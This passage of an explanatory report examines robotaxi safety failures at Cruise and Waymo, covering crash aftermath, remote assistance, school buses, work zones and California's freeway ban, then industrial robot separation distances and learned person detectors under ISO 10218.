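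The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying that its cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. It then recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the October crash. The report does not explain what changed, so it gives no reason to think the cars could now detect a person underneath.

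Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and file extra safety reports for at least two years. It paid another $500,000 to settle the criminal charge, under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the case if Cruise breaks the terms. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and Cruise's driverless service never reopened.

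### Safer responses to a collision

The pull-over was a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is meant to make everyone safer but can itself injure people. To pull over safely after a collision, the car has to detect whether anyone is beneath it or right beside it, where its own body blocks its sensors. Moving out of a live lane may save lives on a motorway, but a stationary car with its hazard lights on is much less dangerous on a city street with a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit.

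The simplest rule is for the car to stay still after any contact with a person, which does not require it to know where the person is. This would probably have worked in San Francisco, because the software already treated the unidentified object as a possible person. The drawback is that stopped cars block streets, sometimes because of a false alarm such as hitting a cardboard box. Cruise's cars had already angered city officials by obstructing traffic and emergency crews. The rule also needs exceptions for places such as level crossings. A stationary car may still have a wheel on someone's leg, in which case rescuers should decide whether to move it.

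Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least a remote worker's permission to move. Since the staff connected within five seconds, the delay could have been short. They would also have needed a view from the side, where the woman's legs were visible, because the first video covered only the collision. Requiring permission takes staff time and depends on a working connection. If the connection fails, the car has to stay where it is, so some streets would still be blocked. A hurried worker could also approve a dangerous movement.

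Cameras or other sensors under the car could detect a person directly, but they add cost, and dirt or water can cover them. If a learned component interprets their images, it needs training examples of a rare situation, and it may also fail without warning. These sensors are better used to stop the car from moving than to allow it to move, because an image that looks empty does not prove that nobody is there.

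A cheaper measure is to use information the car already has. If a pedestrian disappears from tracking just before a collision, the software could assume that the person is underneath until it has evidence otherwise. Making this assumption only after a collision would cause far fewer unnecessary stops than making it all the time. People constantly disappear behind parked vans, and stopping for each one would bring traffic to a halt.

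Cruise could also have kept a safety driver in the car, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests. This would have been expensive, and the Tempe crash shows that such a driver may not be watching the road. But it is much easier to notice a collision than to keep watching for one. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and not have driven on without checking.

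On city streets, the best default is for the car to stay still until it receives remote confirmation that it can move. Sensors under the car would also help, but staying still and waiting for confirmation would probably have prevented the dragging without them.

### Rules on moving off again

Current rules cover parts of this problem. UN Regulation No. 157 requires manual input before a stopped car moves off, but it applies only to cars with someone in the driver's seat. NHTSA's reporting order governs what a company must disclose about a crash but doesn't regulate how the car behaves afterward.

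The European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles come closer to addressing this failure, because they require self-checks or an operator's confirmation before the vehicle sets off again. After a collision with a person, the operator's confirmation is the useful safeguard. Self-checks that look only for faults would have let Cruise's car move, because nothing on it was broken.

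## Waymo, 2025–2026: remote helpers, police signals and roadworks

Waymo's robotaxis already consult remote human agents, and not only after collisions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet drives more than four million miles (6.4 million km) a week. The arrangement works as long as few cars need help at once and each car recognises when it needs help, but both conditions failed between late 2025 and late 2026.

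### What a remote agent does

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle developers about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) answered for the truck developer Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, which the senator's office published in the same file as letters from Waymo, Tesla and others.

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it asks for help from an available remote agent with the right training, sometimes even when its software is confident enough to proceed. Agents don't monitor particular cars between requests. The agent may check whether the car is occupied, answer a yes-or-no question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can also see the car's planned next move.

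Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between them and a car, compared with 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises Waymo for this longer delay and for using agents who have no US driving licence. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when the whole exchange takes several seconds and the car is driving itself. The objection about licences is stronger, because someone who interprets a street scene needs to know the local rules. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in those rules and leaves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions,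 to a US team.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often agents help their vehicles. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would be misleading because the cars resolve most of them alone. But it also withheld the number that the cars did not resolve, so outsiders cannot judge how much the cars depend on people.

### Remote driving at low speed

Tesla has run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025 and lets remote staff drive them as a last resort. An operator can take direct control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla told Markey that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency crews or a Tesla employee to arrive. Two of its robotaxis have crashed while a remote operator was driving.

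Signal delay matters much more in remote driving, because the operator steers using slightly outdated video. Tesla gave Markey no figures for its delay. Motional, another developer, reported 300 milliseconds from the car to the operator and 80 milliseconds back. At 10 mph, a car moves 1.7 m in those 380 milliseconds, and it travels further while the operator reacts. The speed limit makes a collision less severe but does not prevent one.

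Waymo has a much more limited tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026 they had used it only in training. Aurora does not allow remote driving at all. If no agent answers, its trucks must reach safety themselves, for example by pulling off the freeway. These companies avoid the risks of driving by video, but when advice is not enough to free a vehicle, someone has to fetch it.

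### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the software also asks a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

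Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had few problems with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that were counted as needing outside help, although Waymo says that some were ordinary traffic delays. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some of the 829 cars stopped more than once.

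Waymo told the commission that its cars wait at such a junction until an agent has handled the request. In its letter to Markey less than three weeks later, it emphasised that the cars keep making their own decisions while a request is pending. Both statements may be true of different requests, but at some dark signals the car could not move without an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waiting is a cautious choice for one car, but when hundreds of cars wait on the same evening, they block streets that ambulances need.

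Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not clear-cut, because the software determined when a car had to ask for remote help, and Waymo later changed both those conditions and its procedures.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to exclude poor stopping places, such as the middle of a junction.

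### An illustrative queue

The figure of 70 agents comes from Waymo, but the other figures in this example are invented. Suppose that all 70 agents answer requests about dark signals and that each answer takes 30 seconds. They clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then waits about 4.3 minutes (600 ÷ 140).

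| Scenario | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Cars waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 agents, 30 seconds per answer | 200 | 140 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 84 agents (20% more) | 200 | 168 | 320 | 1.9 minutes |
| 70 agents, 20 seconds per answer | 200 | 210 | 0 | None |
| One-third fewer requests | 133 | 140 | 0 | None |

Near the limit, a modest change in demand or speed determines whether a long queue forms or none does. Real requests arrive in bursts, so short queues would also form in the last two cases. A backlog also remains after its cause has ended. If requests in the first case fell to 100 a minute, the agents would need another 15 minutes to clear the 600 cars already waiting.

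The real peak was probably lower, since 600 cars would be nearly three-quarters of the cars that drove in the area. But capacity may also have been lower, because agents handle only the kinds of request they are certified for and were serving other cities at the same time. If 20 agents had been available for dark signals, they would have fallen behind above 40 requests a minute.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If agents answer strictly in order of arrival, they may respond to a car that still cannot move because the one in front of it is waiting for its own answer. Freeing the front car first would be better, but this requires software that treats the cars as a group.

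Waymo's main change was to reduce how often its cars request confirmation from remote agents. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. With fewer requests, the cars cross more junctions without a human check. Whether this is safe depends on how often the agents used to stop a car from making a mistake, which Waymo has not disclosed.

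### Work left to emergency crews

SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, summarised a city hearing on the power cut in March 2026. At least three Waymo cars had got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes for an answer. The surge that overwhelmed the agents who advised the cars also overwhelmed the hotline, which was the backup for dealing with a stuck car. People, mostly Waymo staff or tow-truck drivers, had to retrieve about 60 cars by hand, and emergency crews moved at least two of them. A deputy fire chief told the hearing that remote agents sometimes can't move a car even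 when firefighters get through to them.

City officials objected to becoming "default roadside assistance", and Waymo agreed that its cars rely too much on emergency crews. During the Austin shooting, for example, a police officer moved a robotaxi out of the way. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 California law has required operators to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments also wanted their "avoid the area" notices to reach the cars directly, which would keep some cars from arriving at the scene. Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing.

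Waymo has also called 911 about passengers who turned out to be asleep. An agent watching a motionless person on a screen can't easily tell sleep from a medical emergency, whereas a taxi driver would turn round and try to wake them by speaking louder. Reducing these false alarms would increase the risk of missing someone who is ill, as it would with a monitor for a lone pilot.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while children were still boarding or getting off.

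In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had programmed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software update changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. A car that was correctly waiting for a bus could then determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The car had recognised the bus but applied the wrong rule. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars in November and filed the recall in December.

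On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus, this time after a remote agent's mistake. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

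The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, but the agent may have overlooked the signals or answered too quickly. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture. Neither seems to be the main explanation. The agent was in the United States, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made no difference.

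The case also weakens the assurance that a car can reject bad advice. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer to a question it asked because it was uncertain. The car could have stayed where it was until its own software also judged that the lights were off, or sent the question to a second agent. Either would have kept it behind the bus for a few more seconds or minutes, a far smaller harm than hitting a child.

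The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 update had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo installed it.

Remote staff did better after a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit a child, who got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. An agent called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. Similar human confirmation might have prevented the Cruise dragging, but Waymo may not always require it. The company told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation.

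### Cones and closed lanes

Remote assistance depends on the car recognising that something is unusual. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned roadworks six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs and police lights. He remembered telling his fiancée, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

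Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise work zones, which is a silent failure. Others gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The updated software recognised work zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave the cars better information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available inside work zones.

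The car has to slow down for remote assistance to be useful. At 65 mph (105 km/h), it travels about 145 m in the five seconds that an agent might need to answer, so it could reach the workers before the answer arrives.

Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, but the update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car came upon a *traffic break* on Interstate 280, where police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that someone can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to overtake. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

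### An officer out of sight

Waymo's cars also had trouble at junctions where police direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which draws on Waymo's recall filing, crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

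A human driver would know that the officer was still there and the order still applied. As in Tempe, the software stopped using information it already had. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this problem on 6 November, six months after the collision.

### Why these instructions are hard to learn

The software has to detect an officer or a cone and then work out what the signal means, which is harder. The table gives some examples of what interpreting these signals involves.

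| What the software must work out | Hand signal | Line of cones |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an instruction? | A wave may be a greeting | A cone may have fallen off a lorry |
| Who gave it? | A police officer or a prankster | A road crew or nobody |
| Whom does it concern? | This car or the crossing traffic | Traffic on one side of the line |
| What does it override? | A green light | The map and the lane markings |
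| When does it end? | When the officer changes it, even if hidden meanwhile | Where the closure ends, not at a gap between cones |

If traffic cones stand 15 m apart, a car 2 m wide fits easily between them, and at 65 mph it passes from one cone to the next in half a second. Software that checks only for obstacles will find a clear path through the gap. To recognise a closure, it must treat the cones as a single barrier and give that barrier more weight than a map that shows an open lane.

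Training data make this harder because the normal rules apply in nearly every example. Suppose an officer directs traffic at one in 10,000 junction crossings. A model that always ignored officers would still behave correctly 99.99% of the time, so its average score would hardly reveal the fault. Developers can add simulated examples or give rare ones more weight, but improvised instructions vary a great deal. A traffic break also looks like ordinary slow traffic, which the car has learned to overtake.

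A hand-written rule never to cross a line of cones would be easier to check, but road crews sometimes wave drivers through a gap, and a driver may have to swerve across the line to avoid a crash. A car that obeyed everyone who waved would be easy to misuse. Information from road authorities helps with planned closures, but not with a traffic break that began two minutes ago, unless the police can message the car directly.

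Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, sees driving as a social activity as much as a set of rules, and expects Waymo to learn these situations "recall by recall". He says his first traffic break confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. That response is probably the most useful thing to build in as a default. A car that cannot interpret a police car weaving ahead of it can still keep its distance while it requests help. If Waymo learns only from incidents, road workers will remain exposed to the next unfamiliar one. The November incursions happened after Waymo had corrected its software for work zones.

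### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesman said the cars were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. It continued to serve city streets and to test on freeways with a person behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that those tests must take place outside California.

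Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and one for how they handle junctions where traffic is directed by hand. Each covers 4,488 cars. The first lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Eleven incidents in six weeks are hard to reconcile with Waymo's earlier description of such episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

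Waymo's interim remedy for closed lanes is to keep its cars off freeways. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* compares this to the company's response to flooded roads earlier in the year, when it also restricted where the cars could go. Shrinking the operational design domain is crude, but it works even when the software cannot recognise the hazard. It is also easy to verify by checking whether any cars have entered a freeway.

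The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other unusual road conditions. According to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026), the ban was still in place in late November, after the recalls, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. It told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles (204 million km), its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

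The comparison divides crashes by distance driven and measures the result against the rate for people driving in the same places, and both adjustments are necessary. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November, but this mostly reflects Waymo's share of the state's driverless cars. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

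Serious injuries are a sensible measure because people often fail to report minor collisions but rarely fail to report a crash that puts someone in hospital. Small errors in the rate for human drivers could not explain a 90% difference. Waymo stands to gain from the result, but it reports its crashes to NHTSA without redacting the descriptions, so others can check part of the calculation.

The figures are less informative about deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers would be expected to cause only one or two in 127 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Most of those miles also predate Waymo's public freeway service, which began in November 2025, so they are weak evidence of how the cars drive near roadworks at 65 mph. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired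 the NTSB during the Tempe investigation, told CBS News that driverless cars should meet a higher standard than people do (*California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025).

Waymo's crash record is compatible with the DMV's ban, because a car can be very good at not hitting what it detects and still drive where it should not. At four million miles a week, the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November amount to roughly one every two million miles. The crash statistics don't include these incidents or the ambulance that waited 40 minutes in San Francisco.

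## Robots beside workers: keeping a safe distance

California's ban keeps Waymo's cars away from freeway workers. Factories have long done something similar with industrial robots, which work behind fences and stop when someone opens the gate. But a fence takes up floor space and prevents a person and a robot from working on the same part, so some manufacturers now do without one. They need another way to keep a robot's moving arm from injuring someone.

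The main rules are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for companies that install robots in workplaces. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), the 2025 edition incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a previously separate document on robots that share space with people. The new edition is also more explicit. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

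### Keeping apart or limiting the impact

In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before they can touch. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but limits its force to prevent injury. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) expresses both as limits on the robot's speed. The first limit depends on the person's distance, and the second on how much energy a collision may transfer to the body part the robot hits.

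For a collision in which the person is free to move away, the second limit is:

*maximum speed = F ÷ √(k × m)*

Here *F* is the largest force allowed on that part of the body and *k* is the body part's stiffness. The combined mass *m* is the product of the robot's and the body part's effective masses divided by their sum. For example, if the force limit is 140 N, the stiffness is 25,000 N/m, and the effective masses are 5 kg and 20 kg, then the combined mass is 4 kg and the robot may move at up to 0.44 m/s.

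A robot that could trap a hand against something hard must move more slowly. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured the force and pressure of collisions with an arm that tightens screws on an engine block. They limited the arm to 0.1 m/s near a hand and 0.05 m/s near the head, although it could otherwise work at 1.6 m/s. The job takes much longer at these speeds, so it makes sense to monitor distance too and let the robot move fast when nobody is near.

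### The separation distance

The robot must begin to stop while the person is still far enough away. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as a sum:

*S = v(t + s) + ut + b + C + Z*

The person approaches at speed *v* and the robot at speed *u*. The system takes time *t* to react, and the robot then takes time *s* and distance *b* to stop. *C* allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects them, and *Z* for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

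The figures below are illustrative. In the last column, a learned detector adds 0.3 seconds to the reaction time.

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement while the robot reacts and stops, at 1.6 m/s | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m | 1.6 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 1.28 m |
| Robot's movement before it starts to stop, at 1 m/s | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 m |
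| Robot's stopping distance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowances for reach and measurement error | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation distance | 1.40 m | 2.18 m |

Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm to the safe distance, because the person and the robot are moving towards each other. A circle with a radius of 2.18 m covers more than twice the floor area of one with a radius of 1.4 m, so people would interrupt the robot much more often.

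When a system does not measure a person's speed, a standard assumption is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. Assuming a lower speed makes the required distance much shorter. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small, so the person's movement is 0.18 m rather than the 0.37 m expected at 1.6 m/s. Someone who trips or lunges for a falling part may exceed both speeds.

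### What the sensors detect

A *light curtain* is a row of light beams across an opening, and it stops the machine when something breaks a beam. Its allowance for reach, in millimetres, is 8 × (*d* − 14), where *d* is the size of the smallest object it reliably detects. A curtain that detects a 14 mm finger needs no allowance, while one that detects nothing smaller than 30 mm needs 128 mm.

A *laser scanner* sweeps a beam across a flat plane and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. Both devices respond to a pallet as they would to a leg, because they don't recognise people. This causes unnecessary stops but makes a worker's clothing or posture much less important. They detect only what crosses the beams, so an arm can reach over a scanner's plane unnoticed. Some newer certified sensors cover a volume instead. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in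 safety* describes a camera from the German company Sick that measures distance with light.

A learned detector can distinguish a person from a pallet, or a hand from a thigh, in camera images. But it may miss someone who is crouching, bending over or half hidden behind an engine block, particularly if its training images contained few people in those positions.

Safety engineers rate a protective function by how often its equipment may fail dangerously. One scale uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and another uses safety integrity levels (SIL).

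| Rating | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| PL c | Fewer than 3 |
| PL d or SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| PL e or SIL 3 | Fewer than 0.1 |

Good conventional equipment does much better than the table requires. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop system with a calculated rate of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous operation.

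These rates mostly concern equipment that breaks, so they do not show how often a learned detector fails silently. The detector's developers have to measure silent failures separately, with people in the positions workers actually take.

### Four learned detectors beside an engine block

Bricher and Müller took such measurements using one depth camera and four kinds of neural network, which marked a person with a box, an outline, a set of joint positions or a separate outline for each body part. They compared the networks' estimates with those of a motion-capture system while one test subject stood, sat, walked, gestured and lifted boxes. Each three-minute measurement produced about 1,000 samples.

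They then had the robot tighten three screws while a worker did other jobs around the same engine block. When the worker came too close, the robot slowed to a speed at which contact would be harmless. The researchers timed ten runs with each method.

| Monitoring | Longest delay | Distance a person walks in that time | Average time per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 24.8 s |
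| Outline of the person | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 25.6 s |
| Joint positions | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | 27.0 s |
| None, with the robot always slow | – | – | 35.1 s |

The robot took about 15% less time with the best learned methods than with the laser scanner. One of these methods had the longest delay, but this was probably offset by its ability to identify which part of the body was closest. The robot could then move at 0.1 m/s near a hand, whereas with the scanner it always had to follow the 0.05 m/s limit for the head.

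The detectors were much less impressive as protection. The box method missed the person in 7% of samples during box lifting, and again during one of the walking tests. The percentages don't show whether the misses were isolated or consecutive. Five consecutive misses would have left the person undetected for nearly a second, long enough for them to walk about 1.4 m. The outline method always detected at least part of the person in these tests.

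Individual limbs were harder to detect. When the subject sat 5.5 m from the camera with arms stretched out, the body-part method missed the left forearm in 41% of samples. The joint method missed the right upper arm 31% of the time when the subject was standing only 2.5 m away. If a system misses a hand but detects a thigh, it may apply the thigh's limit of 0.2 m/s, which is twice the speed allowed for the hand.

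Bricher and Müller may also have set their separation distances too short. They left out the robot's stopping distance because the robot was meant to slow down rather than stop. They allowed only 5 mm for the robot's movement during the reaction time, which is enough to cover the 3 milliseconds needed to read its joint positions. But the robot also keeps moving while the camera and network detect the person. At 1.6 m/s, it could travel almost as far as the person in that time, which would nearly double the largest part of the separation distance.

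They describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified system. Because they tested only one person, it can't show whether the detectors work equally well for everyone. The detectors were trained on general photographs, which may include few wheelchair users, very short adults or people in bulky protective clothing. An average miss rate can hide poor performance on such groups. For example, if a detector misses 5% of a group that makes up 2% of the test set and 1% of everyone else, its overall miss rate is only 1.08%. Developers therefore need to report results for each group and each posture.

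### A learned monitor on a production line

The Korean robot manufacturer Neuromeka has tried a learned monitor in one of its own factories. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that inserted and soldered the cables of electric motors. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes with no fence around it, while workers came and went to load parts and collect finished motors.

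A lidar in the corner of the workstation measured the surroundings in three dimensions, and ten times a second a neural network estimated which parts of the space were occupied. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed if something entered the outer zone, which extended 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, and stopped if something entered the inner zone.

The network learned mainly from simulated boxes of random sizes that moved around a model of the workstation. It did not have to recognise a human figure, so a worker's skin colour or clothing should matter less than with a camera. When trained only on simulation, it tended to detect obstacles in empty space. The team corrected this with less than eight minutes of real recordings without people.

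Kim and colleagues estimated how much the monitor slowed production by recording the making of ten motors with workers present and replaying the data under different rules. Their monitor added 9% to the production time. A conventional rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table added 23%. A stop zone that used the separation formula to grow and shrink with the robot's speed added 11%. The replay did not measure how often the monitor missed someone.

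A person walking at 1.6 m/s crosses the outer zone in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, during which the monitor makes only two to four estimates, so the speed of any contact also matters. Kim and colleagues calculated that the robot's moving arm would carry at most 0.295 joules in the outer zone. This is below their limits of 0.49 joules for a hand and 1.6 joules for the chest, but well above the 0.11 joules for the face. They considered contact with the head unlikely because the robot works between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped cable may have their head at that height.

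A simple solution is to slow the robot to 43% of its normal speed instead of 70%. Because energy depends on the square of speed, this would reduce the energy from 0.295 joules to about 0.11. The robot would lose some time whenever someone was nearby, but its safety would no longer depend on everyone standing upright.

Another learned component in the same robot, which judged when a cable was fully inserted, failed silently in 2 of 324 operations. In both cases, a vibrating cable briefly looked correct before slipping partly out. Workers found both faults during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds. If the safety monitor missed a person, the robot could cause an injury that later inspection could not undo, so an error rate that is excellent for soldering would be unacceptable for the monitor. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and do not claim certification.

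### What the certificates cover

At least one person detector that uses machine learning has a safety certificate. Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its NeuraSafe camera sensor had reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. When the sensor detects a person in a dangerous zone, it can stop a machine, prevent it from starting or sound an alarm. The Czech company describes it as the first certified camera sensor of its kind.

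SIL 1 is the lowest level on its scale and allows ten times as many dangerous failures as SIL 2. Invanta's announcement doesn't name the certifying body or give the share of people the sensor misses. The certificate alone doesn't make a workplace safe, because the installer still has to calculate the separation distance for that workplace and check whether SIL 1 is enough for the harm the machine could do. Technický týdeník's *NeuraSafe ochrání s pomocí AI životy na automatizovaných pracovištích* therefore overstates what the certificate does when it says that it makes a workplace guarded by the sensor truly safe.

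Other products with similar descriptions may not offer the same capabilities. The German company LUIS advertises "the world's first safe AI camera" for commercial vehicles, but the camera only warns the driver, and the company aims to add automatic braking later. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced a fast robot arm that has PL d certification and needs no fence. The company credits "Physical AI" but does not say whether the certified detection uses machine learning.

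Sonair, a Norwegian company, obtained PL d and SIL 2 safety certification for a sensor that uses ultrasound to locate people and objects in three dimensions. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* gives the sensor's dangerous failure rate as below 0.15 per million hours and does not describe it as using machine learning. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers only the sensor, so a robot that carries one still needs its own assessment.

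Researchers are trying to make learned detection reliable enough for higher ratings by combining methods. *Person and Object Detection*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a system that looks for whole people and body parts, analyses depth and motion, checks for unfamiliar images and uses several cameras. As with the runway monitors, the benefit depends on the methods failing for different reasons, but steam could affect all the cameras at once.

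### Letting the learned part add caution

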